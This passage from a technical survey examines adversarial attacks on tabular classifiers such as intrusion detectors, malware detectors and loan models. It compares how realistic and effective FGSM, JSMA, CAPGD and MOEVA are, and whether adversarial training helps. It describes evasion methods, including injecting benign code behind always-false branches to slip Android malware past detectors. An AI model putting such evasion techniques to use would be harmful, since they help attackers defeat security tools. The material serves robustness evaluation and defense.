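| Attack | Features changed, average | Records with several values in one category |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 120 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 13.8 | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | 12.7 | At most 0.8% |
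| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | 3.7 | Almost none |
| JSMA | 2.1 | 67% |

JSMA changed the fewest features but failed this check far more often than attacks that changed up to seven times as many. The Carlini-Wagner attacks had other faults. They often changed the entry for the category that already applied, and could push it beyond its limit of 1. For example, the ℓ0 version set one record's Telnet entry to 1.81.

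Some of these failures came from the study's settings. The study did not clip values to their permitted range, and clipping would have removed values such as 1.81. It also set JSMA's step to 0.1, which leaves yes-or-no features at intermediate values. With a step of 1, JSMA would turn a category fully on, so the record would pass the check on types but have two categories at once.

The detection rates also need correcting. The detector caught 75.11% of the unaltered malicious records and 24.88% after either FGSM or JSMA. It had missed almost the same share, 24.89%, before the attacks, so they probably flipped nearly every label, including those of malicious records that already passed as benign. An intruder would leave those records unaltered, and the detection rate would then fall almost to zero.

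Grini and colleagues tested seven attacks on NSL-KDD and found that up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. Removing the invalid records reduced the attacks' measured severity by 52% to nearly 100% in most cases. They call JSMA the most practical attack because it changes few features, although the Carlini-Wagner attack produced the smallest share of invalid records in their results.

Validity figures also depend on small details of the code. Grini and colleagues write that they round yes-or-no features to the nearest whole number, which would restore a TCP entry of 0.9 to 1. Their pseudocode instead converts the values to integers, which in Python turns 0.9 into 0. The same record would therefore pass with rounding but fail with integer conversion.

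### The average of 1.38 features

*Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (Clements, Yang and colleagues, 2019) attacks Kitsune, a detector that learns normal traffic patterns and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. Kitsune describes each packet and the state of its channel with more than 100 statistics. According to the abstract, changing an average of 1.38 features is enough for malicious inputs to fool the detector. The results tables do not include that figure; the closest is 1.21, for the elastic-net attack. The JSMA attack changed 2.33 features and the FGSM attack changed 100.

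Clements and colleagues got these low counts by starting from benign records, so the attacks caused false alarms instead of hiding intrusions. In the other experiment, which appears to have started from malicious records, the elastic-net method had to change 8.74 features on average, FGSM succeeded on 4% of the records, and JSMA succeeded on none. The difference makes sense for this kind of detector, because one extreme value can make normal traffic look abnormal, while hiding an intrusion may require correcting every statistic that looks unusual.

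The changes were also very large. On a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1 in the training data, the elastic-net method's largest change averaged 4.49 in the false-alarm experiment. Real values can exceed the training range, so this doesn't prove that the records are impossible. But a packet that changed one statistic that much would probably change others. Clements and colleagues altered the statistics themselves, and they acknowledge that the size of such a change does not correspond directly to a change in network traffic.

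### The power-grid test

Anthi and colleagues called JSMA more realistic than FGSM, but they did not test whether a power grid could produce their altered records. The records include impedances, which depend on voltage and current. They also list the voltage of each of the grid's three phases and three "sequence components", which engineers compute from the phases to measure how well balanced they are. If all three voltages are 1 and the phases are evenly spaced, the components are 1, 0 and 0. If one voltage drops to 0.7, they become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A real change to one voltage therefore alters at least four features.

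An intruder who can falsify the readings may not need to respect these relations. One attack in the dataset injects false currents, voltages and sequence components to imitate a fault. Inconsistent records could therefore exist, but a simple consistency check in the control room might expose them. Anthi and colleagues did not test such a check either.

They also wrongly describe JSMA's θ as the percentage of features to change and γ as the amount of change, the reverse of their meanings in CleverHans, on which they based their code. Their most damaging attack on one detector used θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4. By their description, it changed 20% of the 128 features, or about 25. If they used the CleverHans settings unchanged, it could change up to 40%, or 51.

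The printed example record doesn't show which reading is right, because it uses 0.1 for both settings. The four features shown differ from the originals only by rounding, such as 0.765000 instead of 0.764515. If the saved records contained these rounded numbers, almost every feature had changed slightly, and the perturbation was no longer sparse.

The reported drops in performance are in F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. Anthi and colleagues averaged it over the benign and malicious classes, weighted by size. The F1 scores on altered records below follow from their tables of correct and incorrect predictions:

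| | Random Forest | J48 decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| F1 in cross-validation on the training data | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| F1 on unaltered test records | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| F1 on altered test records | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Drop caused by the attack, percentage points | 16 | 20 |

These drops match the ones in the abstract. But the text gives the Random Forest's F1 under attack as 0.57, which would be a drop of only 10 points, so this is probably a misprint for 0.51. The table of predictions for the "original test set" is also wrong. It covers 47,026 records, the size of the training set, while the test set has 31,351.

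Both detectors performed badly before the attack. A rule that labels every record malicious had an F1 of 0.58 in cross-validation, not far below their 0.67 and 0.66 on the test data. The Random Forest raised false alarms on 68% of benign records, which the attack did not alter. If its results on benign records stayed the same, its F1 of 0.67 means it detected about 84% of malicious records before the attack, compared with 56% afterwards. The attack therefore reduced detection more than the drop in F1 suggests. This was also the worst result among many combinations of settings, most of which raised the Random Forest's F1.

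### When changing few features helps

Sheatsley and colleagues prefer the ℓ0 norm for network data because it limits the number of changed features, which suits an attacker who controls only a few. They adapted JSMA to obey rules they had extracted from network data, then restricted which features it could change. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that the attack's success rate began to fall significantly when the attacker controlled only about 12 features. With five features chosen at random, the attack still succeeded about half the time.

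These results show that the attack does not depend on a few particular features. However, the altered traffic might no longer do damage, because a random selection can include features that the intrusion itself determines.

An attack that changes fewer features has fewer chances to break a rule. If each change had an independent 90% chance of leaving a record valid, two changes would leave it valid 81% of the time and 100 changes only 0.003%. Real changes are not independent, since changing one feature may require changing others, but the calculation helps explain why FGSM fails so often on network records. A short list of changes is also easier for a specialist to review by hand.

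An ℓ0 limit still doesn't represent an intruder's limited control, because it restricts how many features an attack can change but not which ones. With a limit of five, an attack can choose a different five for every record, while a real intruder can only change the same ones each time. An intruder who controls packet size and timing can change every feature that depends on them, but no others. For this intruder, the evaluator should specify which features the attack may alter instead of how many.

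## Building domain rules into the attack

An evaluator who counts only valid inputs needs an attack that accounts for the domain's rules. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that detects botnet traffic, which comes from computers under an intruder's remote control. PGD got every record misclassified, but none of its altered records was valid. A genetic search with the rules built in also got every record misclassified, and all of its altered records were valid. That search runs the model thousands of times per record, though an attack that needs less computation can often succeed on many of the records first.

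### Five methods on one row

Suppose a detector reads three counts for each minute of traffic: failed logins (F), successful logins (S) and total logins (T). A type rule requires whole numbers, and a sum rule requires T = F + S. The detector raises an alarm if the score 2F − S + T − 13.5 is above 0. The row (6, 4, 10) scores 4.5, and the attack may change each count by up to 2.

| Method | Failed, successful, total | Valid | Alarm |
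|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6, 4, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Filter afterwards | 4.6, 5.4, 8.6 (discarded) | No | No |
| Repair afterwards | 5, 5, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Penalise violations | 4, 4, 8 | Yes | No |
| Genetic search | 4, 4, 8 | Yes | No |
| Change the real traffic | 4, 4, 8 | Yes | No |

PGD with a step size of 0.7 stops the alarm after two steps, but the resulting row breaks both rules. Filtering out this row leaves the evaluator without an adversarial example. Repairing it by rounding F and S and recomputing T sets off the alarm again.

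A penalty changes what the attack maximises. Suppose the attack maximises the negative of the score, minus twice the difference between T and F + S. The invalid row (4, 6, 8) has the lower score, −3.5, but the penalty reduces its objective value to 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. The valid row (4, 4, 8) scores −1.5 and has no penalty, so its objective value is 1.5. If the attack subtracted the difference only once, both rows would have an objective value of 1.5, and the penalty would not favour the valid row. The type rule still requires rounding.

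A genetic search keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and retains the best. For example, (4, 4, 10) and (6, 4, 8) each break the sum rule and set off the alarm. Combining F from the first with T from the second gives (4, 4, 8), which satisfies the rule and does not set off the alarm.

An intruder who changes the real traffic can make two fewer guesses. The monitoring software then recomputes all three counts, so the row obeys both rules. The intruder loses a third of the guesses, and neither rule measures that loss.

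### The methods on real data

Simonetto and colleagues compared four of these methods on botnet records and loan applications. The botnet data has 756 features and 360 relations between them. The loan data has ten relations, one of which fixes the monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $12,000 and changes nothing else, the row becomes invalid because the instalment should be $398.57.

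The table gives the share of records for which each attack found a valid row, a misclassified row, or a row that was both:

| Method | Loans: valid | Loans: misclassified | Loans: both | Botnets: valid | Botnets: misclassified | Botnets: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then filter | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then repair | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty (CPGD) | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
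| Genetic search (MOEVA) | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The repair step used a mathematical solver to search for a valid row close to PGD's output. The solver either found none within the size limit or found one that the model classified correctly.

These results show why filtering is a poor basis for a robustness score. Discarding invalid rows corrects the count of successes but doesn't find the valid adversarial examples that the attack missed. On the botnet data, PGD's success rate is 100% if the evaluator accepts invalid rows and 0% if it discards them. On the loan data, the two rates are 22.2% and 0%, both far too low given MOEVA's success rate of 97.5%.

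Constrained PGD (CPGD) subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss. For a rule that a must not exceed b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a rule that a must equal b, it is |a − b|. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. A row with 12 open accounts and a total of 9 has a penalty of 3. If two rules must both hold, their penalties add up, and if either is enough, the smaller penalty counts. Simonetto and colleagues attribute CPGD's failure on the botnet data to its 360 penalties, which pull the gradient in different and sometimes opposite directions.

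*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses a newer repair method called CaFA. CaFA extracts relations from the data, attacks with a version of PGD for mixed feature types, and then uses a logic solver to adjust selected features until the row obeys the relations. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues say in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) that CaFA produces more successful valid rows than earlier attacks while changing fewer features. They couldn't use it on their own datasets, which had too many rules for the program that extracts relations.

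*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports a method that matches the best penalty attacks at fooling a loan classifier while breaking the domain rules by much less. A system that checks the instalment exactly would still reject a row whose instalment is slightly off.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) added a rule-handling step to two black-box attacks and found that it added little to the total time. Writing the rules may take more effort than running them. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies, of which 38 enforced structural rules and 33 protected features that the attacker could not change. Only 13 did both and also handled relations between features.

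### Changing the real object

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions that an attack on real objects should specify:

- Available transformations: what the attacker can do to the object, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics: what the object must still do, which the evaluator checks with a set of tests.
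- Plausibility: whether a person inspecting the object would take it for a genuine one.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives automatic cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

Changing a real object also has side effects. If an attack in feature space requires a change δ, the object's features usually change by δ + η, where η represents the side effects. For example, adding one function to an app may require adding other code that the function calls. Side effects can help or hinder the attack, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

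Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on the real object can exist only if a feature-space attack exists that obeys the domain's rules. The reverse also holds if the attacker can produce every feature change the rules permit. An evaluator can therefore search feature space first, where each attempt takes less computation. A failed search does not prove the object is safe, and the theorem does not help if the evaluator's rules forbid something real objects can do. Rules extracted from data can easily be too strict in this way.

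They also built an attack that copies code from harmless Android apps into malware. It collects pieces of code containing the features that count most toward a benign classification, and puts each into a minimal app to estimate its side effects. It then adds pieces to the malware, starting with the most useful, until the detector should classify the app as benign. The new code sits behind conditions that are always false, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. Program analysis has difficulty resolving these conditions, which keeps tools that strip unused code from removing the additions.

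The attack succeeded on every app that the code-editing software processed without an error, usually in under two minutes. It also defeated a detector whose designers had spread its weights evenly to force attackers to change more features. The attack changed more features in this case, but the finished apps had similar measurements to those made to evade the ordinary detector, and most of the measurements stayed within the range of harmless apps. The number of changed features was therefore a poor guide to how realistic the apps were.

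### Malware attacks that only add features

Many malware detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a permission. Adding a feature usually leaves the malware working, but removing one may break it. In a separate paper from their work on statistical detection, Grosse and colleagues therefore adapted JSMA so that it could only add features. This requires little modification, since standard JSMA with θ = +1 can only raise features.

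*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) compared this attack with others on a network that used 500 features of Android apps. The network missed 5.6% of malware before any attack.

| Attack | Malware missed |
|---|---|
| Add the most useful features (JSMA) | 32.8% |
| Remove the most useful features | 25.4% |
| Alternate between adding and removing | 27.0% |
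| Add random features | 6.0% |
| FGSM repeated, with rounding | 15.0% |

The add-only rule did not weaken the attack in this test. An attack that can also remove features should do at least as well if it searches thoroughly, so the alternating attack probably did worse because it had to remove a feature at every other step. On a second dataset, the add-only attack evaded detection every time, but the test set contained only about 50 malicious apps.

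Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the original add-only attack changes single lines in an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. The modified app still works as malware, but preprocessing may undo the change, because a program can detect and remove permissions that the code never uses.

### Adaptive-JSMA and A2PM

Sheatsley and colleagues designed Adaptive-JSMA for network data. It can raise some features and lower others, so unlike standard JSMA, it can switch a record's protocol. It treats the protocol as a primary feature, meaning that the protocol limits the values other features can take. It learns these limits from the training data, treating a feature as compatible with a protocol if at least one record contains both.

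When the attack selects a feature that the current protocol doesn't allow, it also changes the protocol. Suppose it switches a record's service from TFTP, a file-transfer service that runs over UDP, to FTP, which runs over TCP. It then switches the protocol to TCP, sets every feature incompatible with TCP to 0, and considers only compatible features in later steps.

In one test on the NSL-KDD dataset, the attack disguised at least 99% of records as benign in three of the four attack classes, but only 4% in the fourth, where a user gains administrator rights. It changed 4.18 features on average, about twice as many as ordinary JSMA did in *A Deeper Analysis*. The settings differed, but some increase is expected because switching protocols legally requires changing several features.

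The rules that Adaptive-JSMA learns cover which features can occur together, but not sums or other numerical relations. They also don't ensure that an altered record still achieves the attack's purpose. Nearly all the altered records had their service set to IRC, a chat protocol, and an intruder flooding a web server can't get the same effect with chat traffic. FENCE handles numerical relations too, by updating each feature together with the others in its family. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) counts FENCE among the attacks that handle the most types of rules.

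Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) introduced the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*. The method works in a gray-box setting and adapts a separate sequence of patterns to each class of traffic. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) explains that the patterns record the intervals of values found in different groups of features. The attack uses these intervals to keep its changes consistent with the data as it adjusts each record step by step.

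Intervals alone can't enforce an exact relation. Suppose the data contains rows with 3 to 8 failed logins, 2 to 9 successful ones and 6 to 15 in total. A row with 4 failed, 6 successful and 8 total logins falls within all three ranges, but the total should be 10. An evaluator who uses A2PM should check exact relations separately.

### How CAPGD improves on CPGD

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, kept CPGD's penalty but changed how the attack searches. Their version, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), maximises

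L′(x) = loss(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where the sum runs over all the rules ω. Each step proceeds as follows:

1. Move along the gradient of L′ and pull the row back within the size limit ε.
2. Combine 75% of this move with 25% of the previous one, so that the attack keeps some of its momentum.
3. Repair every rule of the form "feature = formula" by recomputing the feature. In the login example, this sets T to F + S.
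4. Save the row if L′ is the highest so far.

The first step has size 2ε. In a ten-step run, CAPGD checks whether to halve the step size after steps 3, 5 and 6 and then after every step. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised L′, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best value of L′ hasn't improved since. CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the limit, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid rows.

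CPGD instead shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. With ten steps, the published formula sets the first to ε/10, and each later step is a tenth of the one before. If every step follows a direction of length 1, the run can cover only about 11% of the permitted distance. This may explain part of CPGD's weakness. Steps that were too small similarly made PGD look weaker than FGSM in Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing tests.

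Removing parts of CAPGD showed how much each contributes. On the loan data, the full attack left a TabTransformer network with 27.1% robust accuracy. Removing the adaptive steps raised this to 44.4%, removing the repair raised it to 38.3%, and removing either of the two starts raised it to 38.0%. On the phishing data, removing the repair made no difference for this network, probably because the rules there are inequalities and if-then statements, which the repair doesn't address.

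### Adding the genetic search

MOEVA minimises the model's score for the malicious class, the size of the change and the total penalty together. It starts from copies of the original row, because that row already obeys the rules. In each generation, it combines pairs of rows, mutates the features that the attacker can change, and compares the results. One row beats another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. When choosing rows for the next generation, MOEVA first takes those that no other row beats.

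With the standard settings, MOEVA produces 100 new rows in each of 100 generations, which takes about 10,000 forward passes per record. CAPGD computes only 20 gradients, ten from each of its two starts. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, for a total of 40 passes. The gap in running time is smaller. CAPGD was between about 11 and 75 times faster than MOEVA, depending on the case.

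Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every record, then MOEVA only on those where CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on four datasets: phishing links, loans, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients. They trained five types of neural network for tabular data on each dataset: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. The attacks could make changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5, and an invalid output counted as a failed attack. They measured accuracy only on the class of interest to the attacker, such as phishing links.

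Some of the results, with robust accuracy first and running time in seconds after it:

| Data and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% (1 s) | 18.2% (75 s) | 8.9% (17 s) |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% (1 s) | 0.8% (50 s) | 0.0% (10 s) |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% (3 s) | 55.4% (60 s) | 53.6% (57 s) |
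| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% (5 s) | 13.9% (77 s) | 5.3% (25 s) |
| Botnets, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% (4 s) | 40.8% (107 s) | 40.8% (116 s) |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% (7 s) | 0.0% (157 s) | 0.0% (182 s) |

On the phishing and loan data, CAPGD often found more errors than MOEVA in far less time, so finding valid inputs does not always require a slow search. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA, and it saved the most time where CAPGD succeeded on nearly every record. It also found more errors than either attack alone, because each succeeded on hundreds of records where the other failed. A graph-based search called BF* beat CAA only on the STG loan network, by 0.6 percentage points, and took more than three times as long.

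On the botnet data, CAPGD produced no successful attacks on any of the five networks. CAA therefore gave the same results as MOEVA and took 8% to 16% longer. TabTransformer and STG kept their 95.3% accuracy under both attacks, while RLN fell only from 97.8% to 94.0%.

RLN scored high only because the search stopped too early. The robust accuracy of both RLN and VIME fell below 40% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000. TabTransformer and STG remained robust even at 1,000 generations. An evaluator who sees a high score on data with many rules should run the genetic search for more generations before calling the model robust.

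Engineers can also add rules as a defense. In the 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues added yes-or-no features that record whether exactly one of two other features is at or above its average. An attack that changes either feature may also have to update the new one. The added features cut MOEVA's success rate from 97.5% to 80.4% on the loan data and from 100% to 0% on the botnet data. On the loan data, the defense mainly slowed the search, and MOEVA needed 100 generations to reach an 84% success rate, up from 12 without the defense.

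### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built *TabularBench*, a public benchmark that uses CAA to test more than 200 models. It adds a fifth dataset, Windows malware with 24,222 features, and compares ordinary training with adversarial training and several ways of generating extra training data.

Adversarial training helped some networks far more than others. On the loan data, it raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%. On phishing links, it raised TabNet's from 11.0% to 91.8%. Because these figures cover only the malicious class, a model that labels everything malicious would score 100% with and without an attack. The evaluator also has to check false alarms, using the precision and other measures that the benchmark reports separately.

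The benchmark also compared attacks that had the domain rules built in with attacks that didn't. For networks with ordinary training, robustness to one kind of attack did not predict robustness to the other. A company that used unconstrained PGD to choose a model could therefore pick one that is vulnerable to valid adversarial inputs.

All the malware models kept at least 92% accuracy, but this is too little to support the benchmark's conclusion that they are completely robust. MOEVA tries about 10,000 rows per file, fewer than the number of features, and the botnet results show how much a longer search can change the outcome. In the 2021 study, MOEVA evaded a random forest malware detector 39.3% of the time, though the model and settings were different.

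### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns from large numbers of synthetic tables and can then classify rows from a new table without further training. The user supplies labelled example rows, the context, along with the row to classify. Djilani and colleagues attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with full access to their weights and context:

| Data | Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
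|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| | TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| | TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| | TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

The genetic search matters more here than on most of the earlier networks. On phishing links, TabICL's robust accuracy is 82.9% under CAPGD alone, four times the figure under CAA. Even CAA's figures on this dataset are not final, because robust accuracy more than halved when the search ran for 200 generations instead of 50. Djilani and colleagues left out the botnet and malware data because the models accept at most 500 features, so the study doesn't show how the models would fare with hundreds of rules.

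An attacker doesn't need access to the foundation model. Valid rows that CAA produced against the VIME loan network lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as much as direct attacks on the two models did. As a defense, Djilani and colleagues tried replacing some of the context with adversarial rows, which requires no change to the model's weights. On the loan data, this raised one model's robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%.

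## Replacing costly realistic examples with cheap ones

Engineers who train a model on adversarial examples need thousands of them, so a realistic attack that takes a minute per example can make the training impractical. If unrealistic examples gave the same protection, the engineers could use a faster attack such as PGD instead. In the main study of this question, unrealistic examples protected botnet detectors fully, text classifiers partly and a Windows malware detector hardly at all. Later work on Android malware found cases where unrealistic examples protected better than realistic ones. These results are about training and don't show that testing a model with a faster attack reveals how it will fare against a realistic one.

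### Three domains, equal numbers of examples

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained copies of a model on examples from different attacks, then tested each copy against a realistic attack. They used seven datasets from three domains.

- **Text (three datasets):** The models classified film reviews, offensive tweets and news. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. A second synonym attack, PWWS, served only for testing. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.
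- **Botnet traffic (three datasets):** The unrealistic attack was PGD, and none of its records obeyed the domain's rules. The realistic attack was FENCE, which updates related features together.
- **Windows malware (one dataset):** The realistic attack, AIMED, edits the program file and runs it in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks were PGD and the genetic search MOEVA, with and without its rules. MOEVA counts as unrealistic here because it alters feature values, not program files.

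Within each domain, every attack supplied the same number of training examples (1,500 for malware). Comparisons between domains are less reliable because the training methods differed. The neural networks for botnet detection trained on fresh examples throughout, while the malware detector, a random forest, was retrained once on a fixed set.

### What 1,000 examples take

Dyrmishi and colleagues published the average time per example, from which the last column follows:

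| Domain | Attack | Realistic | Seconds per example | Hours for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| | TextFooler | Yes | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Botnets | PGD | No | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| | MOEVA | No | 36 | 10 |
| | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 12.6 |

On malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, took 22,650 times as long as PGD. On text, the realistic attack took only 3.8 to 4.7 times as long as DeepWordBug. Generating 1,000 realistic examples takes less than 16 minutes for text and for botnets, so computing time is a weak reason to replace them there. The AIMED figure may be too low, since the paper also reports one to two minutes per file, or 17 to 33 hours for 1,000 files.

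MOEVA took almost as long as AIMED but produced no runnable files, so a long computation is not evidence that an example is realistic. The times also exclude the engineers' work, such as setting up a safe environment for running malware.

### How much protection carried over

The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attacks:

| Data | Tested against | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
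|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Rbot) | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet (Virut) | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
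| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

On text, DeepWordBug gave 12% to 56% of the improvement that TextFooler did. The largest gap between the two was 24 percentage points, on offensive tweets. The paper's summary lists it as 16.94 points, which is the largest gap under PWWS only.

In botnet detection, PGD training matched FENCE training in robustness and reduced ordinary performance less. On the Virut data, ROC AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random botnet record higher than a random normal one, fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD training and to 71.9% with FENCE training.

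The perfect botnet scores warrant some caution. FENCE is a gradient-based attack, and Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test the trained networks against a gradient-free one. Simonetto and colleagues showed with a genetic search on other botnet networks that such an attack can make a difference. The Rbot detector also started out poor, with an AUC of 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

On malware, PGD's gain of 0.6 points amounts to about six files out of 1,069. Retraining on MOEVA's examples lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 75.8% with the rules enforced and 75.4% without them, so obeying the rules in feature space did not make the examples useful.

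### Whether more cheap examples help

Comparing attacks on an equal number of examples removes the main advantage of a fast attack, which is that it can produce more of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore extended the DeepWordBug training from 5 passes through the data to 20. The first pass used unaltered text, so the longer run spent about 2.9 seconds generating examples for each training text, compared with 2.8 seconds for TextFooler's shorter run. Even with similar computing time, training with the unrealistic DeepWordBug examples never reached the robust accuracy achieved with TextFooler.

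For malware, robust accuracy stayed flat when the number of unrealistic examples rose from 1,500 to 6,000. This is weak evidence about PGD, because 6,000 PGD examples take only 12 seconds to generate, while 1,500 AIMED examples take about 19 hours. It is stronger evidence about MOEVA, which gave no protection even though 6,000 examples would take 60 hours to generate.

They conclude from this that unrealistic examples that do not help in small numbers will not help in any number. The data support this conclusion for the attacks and numbers of examples they tried.

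### Direction, distance and features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by how closely the unrealistic changes resemble the realistic ones, which they measure in two ways. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two changes, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 0.5 for the dense and sparse changes that stopped the password detector from triggering. "Aggressiveness" is the distance that the attack moved an example, divided by the distance to the nearest genuine example of the target class that the model classifies correctly.

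| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection from unrealistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

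These measures separate malware from the other two domains, but they do not predict the difference between text and botnets. The directions match about equally well in both, and the distances match much better for text than for botnets, where FENCE moved records about four times as far as PGD did on Neris and Virut. From these numbers alone, one would expect DeepWordBug to protect at least as well as PGD.

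The paper explains the text result with another property, the wider spread of TextFooler's examples compared with DeepWordBug's. It explains the botnet result by which features the attacks changed. PGD changed every feature it could, but it changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 far more than the rest, and FENCE relied heavily on the same feature. With several properties to choose from, some property will fit the result in each of the three domains after the fact. A proper test would fix the measure and a threshold in advance and then predict the outcome in a new domain.

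The measurements also have problems. The text measurements come from the model's last hidden layer, where any change that flips the label has to move towards the other class, so some of the similarity is automatic. For malware, the table gives MOEVA's aggressiveness an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629.34, which is impossible for about 1,500 values that cannot be negative. That deviation probably belongs to AIMED, for which the table gives a standard deviation of 0. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average of 42.26.

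The malware comparison also put PGD at a disadvantage. A random forest has no useful gradients, so the researchers computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network and then used them to retrain the forest. These examples barely differed from the originals, and raising PGD's perturbation limit did not increase the difference.

Feature overlap is the most promising part of the explanation. MOEVA changed only features that count how often each byte value occurs, where the rules were easy to satisfy, whereas AIMED also changed features that record which system functions a program imports. Retraining a forest on MOEVA's examples therefore gave it no examples of altered imports to learn from.

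### Contrary results on Android

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, dispute the conclusion about malware. They trained Android malware detectors on PGD or JSMA and tested them against two realistic attacks. One was the code-copying attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which they call PK-Greedy and which uses full knowledge of the detector. The other, EvadeDroid, works without that knowledge. PGD and JSMA could change the same number of features, so the study does not compare dense with sparse attacks.

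The table shows the robust accuracy that neural networks gained from each kind of training:

| Features (changes allowed) | Tested against | PGD | JSMA | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (50) | PK-Greedy | 32.6% | 59.3% | 63.6% (PK-Greedy) |
| | EvadeDroid | 27.6% | 48.4% | 0.3% (PK-Greedy) |
| 10,000 (80) | PK-Greedy | 26.4% | 36.3% | 0.0% (EvadeDroid) |
| | EvadeDroid | 29.6% | 50.9% | 17.7% (EvadeDroid) |
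| 379 (90) | PK-Greedy | 45.7% | 47.8% | 63.2% (PK-Greedy) |
| | EvadeDroid | 57.6% | 61.0% | 31.0% (PK-Greedy) |
| 379 (50) | PK-Greedy | 47.4% | 51.2% | 86.0% (EvadeDroid) |
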